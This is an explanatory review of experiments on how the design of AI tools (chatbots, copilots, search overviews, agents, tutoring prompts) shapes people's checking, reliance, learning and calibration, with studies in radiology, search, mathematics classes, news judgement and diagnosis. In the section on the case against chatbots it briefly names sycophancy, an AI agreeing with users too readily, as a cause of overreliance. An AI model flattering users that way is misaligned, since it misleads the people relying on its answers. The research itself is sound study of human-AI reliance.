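# How the Design of AI Tools Affects Scrutiny, Delegation and Belief

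## Kinds of AI tool and how reliance on them is measured

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to the text it is given. People use the model through a product, which determines where the answer appears, how much the user has to type and whether sources are shown beside the answer. The same model can run behind a chat window, a writing assistant, the summary at the top of a search page, or a program that completes whole tasks on its own. Researchers in computing, psychology, economics and medicine have run experiments on whether these differences change how carefully people check what they get, how much they hand over, and what they end up believing. Few of these experiments change only the product while keeping the model the same, so when users of one tool do better than users of another, the cause may be the interface, the model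 or the task.

### One question, four tools

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of search tools that used the question of whether traction, a treatment that pulls on the spine, helps low back pain. The trial used this question because it has a firm answer. According to the Cochrane Reviews, which sum up the medical evidence on a treatment, traction does not help.

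A general chatbot is a separate conversation window that takes any request and replies in prose. It cannot see the leaflet, so the physiotherapist has to type in whatever matters, such as who the readers are and what kind of back pain they have. The physiotherapist can ask for sources or rephrase the question, but has to leave the conversation to check the answer independently.

A copilot is an assistant built into the software the user is working in, in this case a word processor. It takes the draft as its request. When the user types "Traction is", a continuation appears in grey, and the user can accept it with one keystroke. Seeing the suggestion inside the sentence it would complete makes its tone and fit easy to judge, but doesn't make it any easier to tell whether it is true.

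Typing the question into a search engine may bring up an AI overview, a generated answer above the list of results. A short query is enough, and users can check the answer against the results directly below it, but they don't have to scroll down.

An agent carries out many steps on its own after one instruction and returns a result. The physiotherapist asks for a one-page leaflet on back pain, and the agent searches, reads, drafts and saves the file. The instruction has to be good because the physiotherapist may not get another chance to correct anything until the end. By then, the claim about traction is one of thirty sentences in a leaflet that looks finished.

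*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes copilots from agents in much the same way for programmers. The copilot is GitHub Copilot, which completes code at the cursor and answers questions in a chat panel, while the programmer moves the work forward. The agent is OpenHands, which takes a plain-language description, then edits files, runs the code and revises it. The programmer can look through an overview of the changes.

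Other researchers use the word "copilot" differently. Bink and colleagues use it for a chat panel beside the search results that coaches people in judging sources and avoids answering their question. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Copilot is the brand name of a conversational assistant that bases its replies on a Bing web search, so it is effectively a general chatbot. Participants in that study most often pictured it as a search engine that summarises what it finds, which is roughly correct. A finding about "copilots" means little unless the reader knows which kind of tool was studied.

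### Measuring reliance

Reliance means acting on AI advice, whether or not the advice is right. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against inferring reliance from trust or trust from reliance. A person may have little trust in a system but still have to use it, or may trust it a lot because it tends to agree with them.

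Most of these experiments share a basic design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. In a typical trial, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of someone, makes a yes/no prediction about that person and rates their own confidence from 1 to 7. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation, predicts again and gives a second confidence rating. The simplest measure from this design is the switch fraction, which is how often people who disagreed with the AI at first switch to its answer.

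When the answer is a number, researchers can also ask how far people move. The weight of advice is the movement as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone guesses that a town has 40 cafés, the AI says 60, and the person settles on 55. The person moved 15 of the 20 cafés towards the advice, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a first guess of 40, advice of 41 and a final answer of 45 give a weight of 5.

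Researchers have to correct for this somehow, and reasonable methods can give different results. In the forecasting experiment of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), one analysis left out every round with a gap of less than five units and trimmed the ratios to between 0 and 1. Enterprise AI then had the lowest average weight, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Another analysis pooled the rounds in a regression, which gives rounds with wide gaps more influence. There enterprise AI had the highest weight, at 0.65, compared with 0.55 for each of the others. The uncertainty was large (0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI), so neither ranking is very reliable.

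Nor does a weight of 0.75 tell anyone whether the move was wise. That takes a standard for how far a person ought to move, and for yes/no questions Bayes' rule supplies one, provided the person knows how accurate the adviser is. Say the AI is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and the person gives the answer it recommends a 30% chance beforehand. The AI makes this recommendation in 80% of the cases where it is correct and in 20% of the cases where it is not. The new probability is

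(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

so the person should move from 30% to about 63%. Someone who stops at 45% has underreacted.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the adviser's accuracy. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An on-screen AI assistant then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could revise their estimates. About half had received details of the AI's accuracy. The economists point out that there is no single Bayesian answer for the rest, because the answer depends on what each participant assumes about the AI.

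Across 60,252 pairs of beliefs, the average move towards the recommendation was only 7 percentage points. Participants moved further when the AI contradicted a view they were nearly sure of than when they were undecided, with or without the accuracy details. Bayes' rule implies the opposite. If an adviser is right 80% of the time, someone who gives the advised answer a 2% chance should raise that to about 8%, while someone who gives it a 30% chance should raise that to 63%.

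People also seem slow to learn how good an AI is. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) watched an AI succeed and fail, and revised their opinion of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half (0.52) as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

What an employer or a patient mostly wants to know is how often the final answer is right. For that, two rates suffice. The agreement rate is the share of cases with right AI advice in which the user ends with the right answer. The recovery rate is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the user still ends with the right answer. If q is the AI's own accuracy, then

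accuracy with AI = q × agreement rate + (1 − q) × recovery rate

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one group of 20 people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, while seeing ChatGPT-5's answers and explanations. The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%. The group's agreement rate was 89.2% and its recovery rate was 47.5%. The sum is therefore 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%, which matches the group's reported accuracy.

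Two hypothetical interfaces present advice from the same AI, which is right 80% of the time. Users of the first have an agreement rate of 95% and a recovery rate of 20%, so they are right 80% of the time overall, no more often than the AI alone. Users of the second are warier, with rates of 90% and 50%, and are right 82% of the time, even though they reject more good advice. With a more accurate AI, the first group can do better.

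On a multiple-choice question, a user who rejects a wrong suggestion may still fail to recover, because they may pick another wrong option. Neither rate separates what the AI contributed from what the person already knew. Raees and Papangelis describe two ways of scoring reliance. Under the older one, a person who was wrong at first, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as overreliant, even though the AI may have changed nothing. The newer one, which ten of their 22 studies use, includes only cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, or the reverse. To separate the two contributions, a full comparison also needs the accuracy of the AI alone, the person alone, and the person with the AI.

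Calibration measures how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure about each of ten answers and gets six of them right is badly calibrated, and will see little reason to check. Delegation needs a different measure, because a person who hands a task or decision to the AI, instead of taking its advice, leaves no first and final answer to compare. Researchers have to look at what people hand over and what comes back.

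These methods do not fit chatbots very well, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). A long conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice. A reply may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and a question about a career or a marriage may have no correct answer to score against. The paper suggests measuring instead how much of the AI's wording remains in the user's final draft, whether users click on sources, and whether they notice errors that researchers have planted.

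The judge-advisor procedure may also reduce the reliance it is meant to measure, because asking for a first answer makes people think before they see the AI's. Designers use the same step, which they call cognitive forcing, to reduce overreliance. Twenty of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used a procedure with two or more steps. Ordinary chatbots do not ask for a first answer, so laboratory figures may understate how much people rely on them at home or at work.

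### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest medical estimate of the bias from a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues). In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for findings in breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by what appeared to be a newly developed AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

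| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column is an agreement rate and the last column is a recovery rate. The five veteran radiologists had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Even they misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

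However, the table compares right advice with wrong advice, not AI with no AI, so it doesn't show how many of those mammograms the radiologists would have misread unaided. The share of wrong suggestions, 12 in 40, was also far higher than in systems that hospitals use, as Sánchez notes. At that share, the formula gives the inexperienced readers an overall accuracy of about 62%. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, and their accuracy with right and with wrong advice stayed the same, it would give 77%. Those two rates might change, though, because readers who seldom see an error may stop looking for one.

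*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, has an unaided baseline because its nine readers each went through 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

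An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The review also cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some of what is called automation bias may just be how people respond to advice from any source when they are unsure.

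People can also reason correctly and still follow wrong advice. The person who moved from 30% to 63% applied Bayes' rule correctly, but will favor the wrong answer every time the adviser errs. The radiologists had just seen ten suggestions, all correct, which gave them some reason to defer. People are biased when they defer more than the AI's record and their own evidence justify, and a low recovery rate alone cannot establish that.

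### The case against the chatbot

So far the product around the model has been one of several possible influences. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) suspect it is the main one. They argue that the general chatbot weakens user agency, meaning people's capacity to direct their dealings with AI, judge the results for themselves and have a say in how AI develops. They base this argument on other people's studies and report no experiment of their own.

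The paper's concern is that chatbots usually give one answer, although it concedes that they look like very free tools because users can ask anything, and ask again if they dislike the reply. A search engine returns a list of sources that the reader has to compare, and a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in the formulas. A chatbot combines those intermediate steps into a single fluent reply, so the user cannot see which viewpoints were left out. Trying a second chatbot may not help much. In one study the paper cites, models of different makes and sizes all gave one of the same two answers when asked for a metaphor for time.

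Such a reply is also hard to dispute, because chatbots rarely signal that an answer is open to challenge and more often offer a choice of what to do next. Users who want the opposing view have to know how to prompt for it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that even references can discourage checking, by giving the impression that someone has already done it. They expect that over months and years, people who receive finished answers will lose both the skill and the will to frame a problem and weigh the evidence.

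They would prefer AI tools that handle a defined part of a job and leave the user to pose the problem and interpret the result. Such tools could have sliders, structured queries or citations to documents the user has supplied. Any remaining chatbots could give several answers when a question has more than one. Their criticism is limited to the dominance of general-purpose chatbots, and they acknowledge that the long-term effects still need study. They also accept that conversation suits some people well, such as language learners and users with certain disabilities.

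Parts of the argument also apply to other AI tools, which weakens it as a case against chatbots in particular. An AI overview also gives one answer, and an agent hides more intermediate steps than any conversation does. A chatbot at least lets the user object. Ibrahim and colleagues also count confident wording and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) among the causes of overreliance. Both are traits of the model and can appear in any product that uses it. If they cause most of the overreliance, changing the interface will do little to reduce it.

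An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving two groups the same model, one through an open chatbot and the other through a tool that shows alternatives or leaves part of the work to the user. If Ghosh and colleagues are right, the chatbot group should open fewer sources and have a lower recovery rate. Equal recovery rates would be evidence against their claim.

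## Tools that give answers and tools that ask questions

Ghosh and colleagues want AI tools that leave the judging to the user. Bink and colleagues built one, the copilot that coaches people in judging sources but doesn't answer their question, and tested it on the back-pain question and two similar questions. They hoped it would protect people from a wrong answer at the top of the page.

The researchers paid 261 people £1 each for an estimated seven minutes' work. Each person was randomly given one yes/no question about whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, traction with back pain, or melatonin with jet lag. According to Cochrane, the answer is no for the first two and yes for melatonin. Participants could enter any search queries and open any results. They then answered the question and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

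Each participant searched on one of three pages, also picked at random. The first showed a plain list of results. The second added an AI overview above the list, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from the search snippets. When a query sought a direct answer to the medical question, the researchers had the model give the wrong one. The third page had the same misleading overview plus the copilot, which ran on the same model. The copilot's advice came from standard lessons in digital literacy, such as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it. The copilot could see only the messages people sent it, not what they searched for or opened.

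| Page | People | Correct answers | Opened at least one result | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain results | 88 | 65.9% | 85.2% | 5.33 |
| Results with a wrong AI overview | 81 | 43.2% | 64.2% | 5.27 |
| The same, with the copilot | 92 | 52.2% | 42.4% | 5.08 |

The wrong overview clearly made people less accurate. After adjusting for the question and for how familiar people were with it, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.26 times the odds on the plain page. A gap that size would very rarely arise by chance (p < .001). People who saw the overview were 23 percentage points less accurate than people who didn't but about as confident, which is a failure of calibration.

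### Did the copilot undo the damage?

Bink and colleagues write that performance with the copilot "matched baseline levels" on the plain search page, and suggest that the coaching may have helped people resist the overview. Their evidence is that the copilot group did not differ significantly from the plain-search group. The copilot group's odds of a correct answer were 0.49 times those of the plain-search group. The p-value of .043 was below the usual threshold of .05 but above the .0125 that the researchers had set in advance. They had divided .05 by four because they were testing four hypotheses, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive.

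The difference between the copilot page and plain search missed the stricter threshold, but that doesn't show the two performed equally well. The published estimate and its standard error imply a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.25 to 0.98, which widens to about 0.2 to 1.2 at the stricter threshold. The copilot page may therefore have been much worse than plain search or slightly better. To show that the two were equivalent, the researchers would have had to name a difference too small to matter and find that the whole interval fell within it, which was unlikely with about 90 people in each group.

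The plain page is also an awkward comparison because it lacks both the copilot and the wrong overview. The page with only the overview is a better one, since it differs from the copilot page only in lacking the copilot. The copilot group did nine points better than the group given that page. Bink and colleagues do not test that difference, but a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% interval from about 6 points worse to 24 points better, so the coaching may have helped a good deal or not at all.

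The overview was wrong whenever people asked it the question, so 43.2% and 52.2% are roughly recovery rates. Nobody in the trial saw a correct overview, so there is no agreement rate. If the nine-point gain is real and overviews are right 90% of the time, the coaching would add 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points to overall accuracy. But if it also made people doubt correct overviews, a one-point drop in the agreement rate would cancel the whole gain.

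### Three minutes in the chat

The researchers had expected the coaching to send people to the sources, but it seems to have done the opposite, since fewer than half of the copilot group opened any result. The trial's planned test did not detect this. It showed no significant difference in the average number of results people viewed, which was 2.00 on the plain page, 1.88 with the overview and 1.62 with the copilot. But those averages match the trial's total of 311 clicks only if they exclude the 95 people who opened nothing. With everyone included, the averages are about 1.7, 1.2 and 0.7.

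The most likely reason is that the conversation with the copilot, which was meant to prepare people to read the sources, used up time they might have spent reading them. Of the 92 people who had the copilot, 89 wrote to it, nearly all of them before they searched. They exchanged about five rounds of messages, which took an average of three minutes of a seven-minute task. Bink and colleagues suspect that some people were tired by the time they reached the results.

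People who opened at least one result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who opened none. Part of that gap arises because most of the people who opened nothing had been shown a wrong overview. Judging by each group's accuracy, this would account for only about four of the 22 points. The other 18 could come from reading the results or from differences between the people who chose to open them and those who didn't, since nobody was assigned to open results.

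Opening a result didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Snippets that contained only a "yes" were about twice as common as those that contained only a "no". People also preferred them, choosing a "yes" in 97% of the first clicks that went to either kind. Accuracy was 41.7% on antioxidants and 32.6% on traction, where the right answer was no, compared with 89.4% on melatonin. One participant concluded from the snippets alone that most websites said the treatment worked. Lateral reading is good advice when other sources are better than the first one, but here many of them favored the same wrong answer.

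Many users did not want a coach. They typed in the medical question and expected an answer, as they would with ChatGPT. Some left after a single message, when the copilot replied that it would help them find the answer themselves. One participant objected, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Another asked the copilot to limit its sources, apparently believing that it was searching the web in the background. People who already knew how to judge a source sometimes found the advice redundant.

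Others liked it. "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking," one person wrote, and another compared the questions to active learning. Among people who stayed for more than one exchange, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.23 with each exchange, but the interval ran from 0.97 to 1.61, so this too could be chance. The copilot group was slightly less confident, though the difference was well within chance. Bink and colleagues read it as a sign of intellectual humility, but people who had just spent three minutes failing to get an answer might feel less sure for other reasons.

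Getting people to think through a full conversation takes a lot of their time and effort, so designers have tried lighter kinds of friction, such as a short pause in each chatbot turn. The best argument for a coach is that a person who has learned a skill such as lateral reading can use it on the next question, with or without a copilot. Bink and colleagues ran a single session and say that they cannot assess whether the skill lasts.

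### Practising with a chatbot, then without one

A mentor will sometimes hold back an answer because the learner will benefit more from finding it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with current AI systems, which it describes as short-sighted collaborators built to give instant answers. If this description is right, measuring people's accuracy with the tool is not enough. Researchers also have to take the tool away and test people again.

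The best-known experiment of this kind took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports on nearly a thousand students in about fifty mathematics classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic such as combinatorics, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

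Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes practiced with their textbooks and notes. Others used a laptop with a plain chat window that ran GPT-4, called GPT Base. A third set of classes used GPT Tutor, which ran the same model in the same window. The two tools had different prompts, which the students could not see. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces both. GPT Base's prompt contained the problem and instructions to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions. GPT Tutor's prompt contained instructions to ask for the student's own work first, give only enough help for the student to make progress, and never provide the full solution. It also contained the correct answer and a list of common mistakes, which teachers at the school had written.

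| Practice tool | Practice score | Exam score without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Scores are out of 100, and the two GPT rows add the estimated effect of the tool to the textbook group's average. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same. The exam loss with GPT Base was 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10. A simpler comparison of averages, registered before the experiment, gave a loss of 3.5 points. The loss is real but moderate, and it came after about an hour of practice in each session.

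Students using GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as classmates using textbooks, but no better on the exam half an hour later. Practice scores alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much either tool taught. The interval for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so any benefit was probably small. The hints prevented the harm, but there is no sign that they taught more than the textbook did.

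Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that the plain chat hurt students by teaching them wrong methods. Students might have learned such methods because GPT-4 was bad at these problems. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If students had picked up its errors, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the ones GPT-4 solved with faulty logic. The faulty logic lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their exam scores.

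They think instead that students used the tool as a crutch. An arithmetic error in the tool's solution lowered practice scores about as much as an error in method, although high school students should be able to catch an arithmetic error if they are reading the solution. The students' messages also suggest this. In the fourth session, 36% of opening messages to GPT Base just asked for the answer, and another 26% pasted in the question. With GPT Tutor, the most common opening message by then was an attempted answer, at 24%.

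GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways: its prompt contained the correct solutions, and it withheld them from students. The researchers' breakdown by error rate helps to separate the two effects. For a problem that GPT-4 never got wrong, the estimated practice gain is 36 points with GPT Base and 34 points with GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's large lead in practice therefore seems to come mostly from having the right answer in its prompt, not from giving hints. On the exam, the corresponding estimates are 3.5 points below the textbook group for GPT Base and 2.9 points above it for GPT Tutor. Either difference could be due to chance, but the estimates give no reason to think that a more accurate model would fix the learning problem with GPT Base. Greater accuracy would raise practice scores, but students who copied correct solutions would still miss the practice of solving problems themselves.

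Both tools in the experiment were chatbots that used GPT-4, but a few paragraphs of hidden instructions were enough to change what students typed and how well they did afterwards. This supports Ghosh and colleagues' claim that design matters, but it is evidence against their claim that conversation itself is the problem.

Students could not tell how much they had learned. After each exam, the researchers asked them how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. The GPT Base students had done worse than the textbook group but gave about the same answers. The GPT Tutor students had done no better than the textbook group but thought they had. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time than the textbook group for access to the tool, 2.2 minutes more for GPT Base and 3.7 more for GPT Tutor. If students choose tools by how much they seem to learn from them, they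 will probably pick a tutor over a textbook in the mistaken belief that it teaches them more, and they will have no reason to avoid a plain chat like GPT Base.

The exam directly followed the practice in the same class session, so the experiment measured what students had learned that day and not whether they were worse at mathematics by the end of the term.

### An open chatbot that helped

An ordinary chatbot does not always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. In half of the sessions, students could use any AI tool and were given a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. In the rest, they could not use AI. All the students then took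 a five-question test, and a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, all without help.

The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test, where the others averaged 56.3%, and 3.9 points higher a week later, when the others averaged 50.0%. Graders also preferred the essays these students wrote unaided in the second session. In standard deviations, the gain on the immediate test was 0.28, compared with a loss of about 0.19 in the Turkish exam.

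Neither ChatGPT nor GPT Base had instructions to withhold answers, so the explanation is probably how the students used them. The Middlebury students in the AI group most often asked for explanations; 56% did so at some point, and 29% asked for a draft. They also spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes argue that AI makes an hour of study more productive when it tutors students, but removes the reason to study when it writes for them. In their experiment, the first effect was larger.

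The type of task may matter too. Students learn mathematics mostly by working through problems, so a student who gets the solution from GPT-4 misses most of what the practice was meant to teach. An essay about carbon capture requires both understanding the subject and writing 500 words, and a student can delegate some of the writing without losing much of the understanding. The incentives also differed. In Turkey, the practice problems counted towards students' grades, so asking for the answer had an immediate benefit. At Middlebury, staff told students that their main task was to learn the topic and that tests would follow.

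Contractor and Reyes used the conversation logs to class 61% of the AI users as using AI to support their own work, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. The students who had it do the work handed in better essays on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later. The other two groups still scored above the students without AI. This fits the Turkish results, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked it to write the essay may have cared less about the topic to begin with. That group was also very small, since 9% of the AI users is probably fewer than ten people.

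The Middlebury students had a better idea of what AI did for them. At the end, the researchers asked everyone how much access to AI had changed their test scores, or would have. Those who had used it gave estimates close to the measured effect, while those who had not used it overestimated the effect. Students may notice more easily that an explanation has helped them than that a copied solution hasn't.

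Results from other studies are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a loss of skill among programmers who learned a new software library with AI, and gains among customer-support agents. They also point out that many experiments test specially restricted tutors or let students stop when they like, and that in the second case a poor result may only mean that students with AI spent less time studying. In their own experiment, all students had the same 35 minutes.

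### Four weeks of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab ran a longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025). They asked 67 people in the United States and Britain to tell real news items from AI-generated fakes in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each item was a headline with a picture.

In every session, participants first judged four items on their own. They then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. The chatbot was GPT-4o with web search, instructed to persuade participants of the right answer if they were wrong and to back them up if they were right. Finally, participants judged four new items without the chatbot.

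With the chatbot, accuracy went up by about 21 percentage points on average. People who had been wrong changed their answer 81% of the time, and people who had been right kept theirs 99% of the time. The chatbot was never wrong about the items used, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it misclassified. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people recover from bad advice, and a chatbot would help less with fresh news.

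At the end of each session, participants judged new items alone. Their accuracy on these items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the fall was on fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about level, but it would have risen if people had simply become more inclined to call everything real. Rani and colleagues describe this as a paradox in which AI helps people immediately but undermines their judgement later.

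The study had no control group that judged the same news over the same four weeks without a chatbot, which the paper lists among its limitations. So the fall might have nothing to do with AI. The three sessions used only 49 items in total, and if the fakes in week 4 happened to be better made, the results would look like a loss of skill. People may also have become bored by the third session, at the end of 40 minutes of judging and chatting. The experiments in the Turkish school and at Middlebury can rule out such explanations because other students did the same tasks without AI.

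A second measurement from the same study shows a smaller decline. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot that day, which Rani and colleagues call the cleaner indicator of learning. If four weeks of using a chatbot had weakened people's ability to spot fakes, their accuracy on this measure should have fallen by week 4. It was 6.8 points lower, but the interval ran from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so it may not have fallen at all. In week 2 it had been slightly up. The researchers suggest that the steeper drop in the first measurement came partly from short-term dependence or fatigue right after using the AI.

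MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* left out this distinction. It reported that unaided performance had declined by 15 percentage points "compared to before the study started", but the comparison is with the end of the first session, when participants had already used the chatbot once. MIT Media Lab's own summary, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, is more careful and places the decline immediately after using AI.

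The firmer finding is that after three sessions going through the evidence on a dozen news items with a well-informed chatbot, people were no better at judging the next one. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found the same with 80 people. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot but was back at 60% on new items without it.

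Some participants thought otherwise. Rani and colleagues used participants' written comments to class 18 of the 67 as "progressive learners", who came to feel over the month that the AI was teaching them, and another 14 as "dependency developers", who became more passive. These labels deserve some caution because the paper quotes the same participant, in nearly the same words, as an example of both a dependency developer and a "growing skeptic" who had pulled away from the AI.

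### Telling and asking

Valdemar Danry, one of the study's two lead researchers, told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. This comes from a separate analysis in which the researchers had a language model label each conversation for 21 tactics, such as asking guiding questions, pointing to flaws in the picture or playing devil's advocate. They then looked at which tactics were associated with higher accuracy on fake items.

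Guiding questions were associated with slightly, but not significantly, lower accuracy during the conversation and with higher accuracy on new items afterwards. The correlation with later accuracy was 0.29 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), with a p-value of .047. With 21 tactics compared against several kinds of accuracy, a few results at that level would be expected by chance. Bink and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold even though they ran only four tests.

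All of the participants used the same chatbot, and none were assigned to receive questions or answers. The chatbot was instructed to argue with people who were wrong, agree with people who were right, and respond to the reasons they gave, so someone already good at spotting fakes would get a different conversation from someone who was not. Consistent with this, guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with accuracy before that day's conversation. The questions may have made people better at spotting fakes over the weeks, as the researchers suggest, or people who were already better may have led the chatbot to ask more questions.

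Some kinds of question looked unhelpful. People tended to do worse on the new items when the chatbot asked how confident they were (a correlation of −0.42), and accuracy during the conversation was much lower when it played devil's advocate. If these correlations reflected cause and effect, designers would need to choose carefully what the tool asks.

The Turkish classroom study is stronger evidence than the MIT conversations that asking works better than telling, because its researchers decided which students got hints and which got solutions. Students with hints did better in the exam than students with the plain chat, by about 3 points in the simple comparison and 5 in the adjusted one, but no better than students with a textbook.

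## Doctors and law students with an open chatbot or a structured assistant

A tool that withholds answers makes sense for students, who are there to learn. But patients need the right diagnosis whether or not their doctor learns anything from it. For professionals, the design question is usually how to combine their judgement with the output of a model that may be more accurate than they are.

In an early trial, giving doctors a chatbot to use as they liked achieved little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 physicians in the United States, about half of them residents (doctors still training in their specialty). Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Everyone could use the usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Half also had ChatGPT Plus, a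 general chatbot that ran GPT-4.

For each case, the physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests to order. Graders marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the chatbot may have helped a little or not at all. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases without a physician, its median score was 92%.

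Half of the physicians therefore had access to a model that scored far higher than they did, but they benefited little from it. Members of the public have had similar trouble with medical chatbots. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds before testing GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had to write theirs during the hour. Goh and colleagues propose training doctors to write prompts, building ready-made prompts into hospital software, or having the chatbot point out findings that don't fit a diagnosis, but the trial tested none of these. The scores also don't show whether physicians failed to get good answers from GPT-4 or got them and rejected them.

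The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Twelve of the 19 points were for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, and only two were for the final diagnosis. A language model readily fills in every box with well-written evidence, while a physician with six cases to finish in an hour may write down less than they know. Part of GPT-4's lead could therefore reflect fuller answers rather than better diagnoses. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because the interval for the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians without it ran from 2 to 30 percentage points.

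### Two assessments and a comparison

Several of the same researchers then built a version with a long hidden prompt that set out how the clinician and the AI would work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested it on 70 clinicians with the same six cases and scoring. The system was still a chat window running GPT-4, and the researchers did not retrain the model.

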